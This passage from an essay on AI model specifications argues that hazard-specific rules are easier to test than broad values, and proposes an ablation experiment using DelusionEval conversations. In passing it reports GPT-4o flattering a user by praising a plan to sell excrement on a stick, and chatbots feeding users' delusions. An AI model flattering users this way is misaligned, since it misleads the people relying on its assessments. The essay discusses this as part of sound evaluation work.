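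The record so far supports specific rules more than general ones, at least for known hazards. In Tetteh and colleagues' tests, rules derived from particular hazards made a tool safer, but a general instruction did not. OpenAI's Spec had included the aim of benefiting humanity since its first edition, yet GPT-4o still praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick.

Neither example is a fair test of principles that a developer has carefully trained into a model. A better test would be to train one model on the whole Spec and another on everything except the clause on delusions, then give both the conversations from *DelusionEval*. If the second model did almost as well, the broad values would have covered a hazard that its rules didn't mention. The test would be slightly too easy for the second model, because a model trained today has probably read news stories about chatbots and delusions.

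OpenAI has not published evidence of this kind, but Infobae reports that the company is exploring new ways to train models on the values and plans to share the results. Until it does, broad principles are best treated as a backup for hazards that nobody has listed. Once someone identifies a hazard, a developer has little reason to leave it to the model's judgement, because a specific clause is much easier to test.
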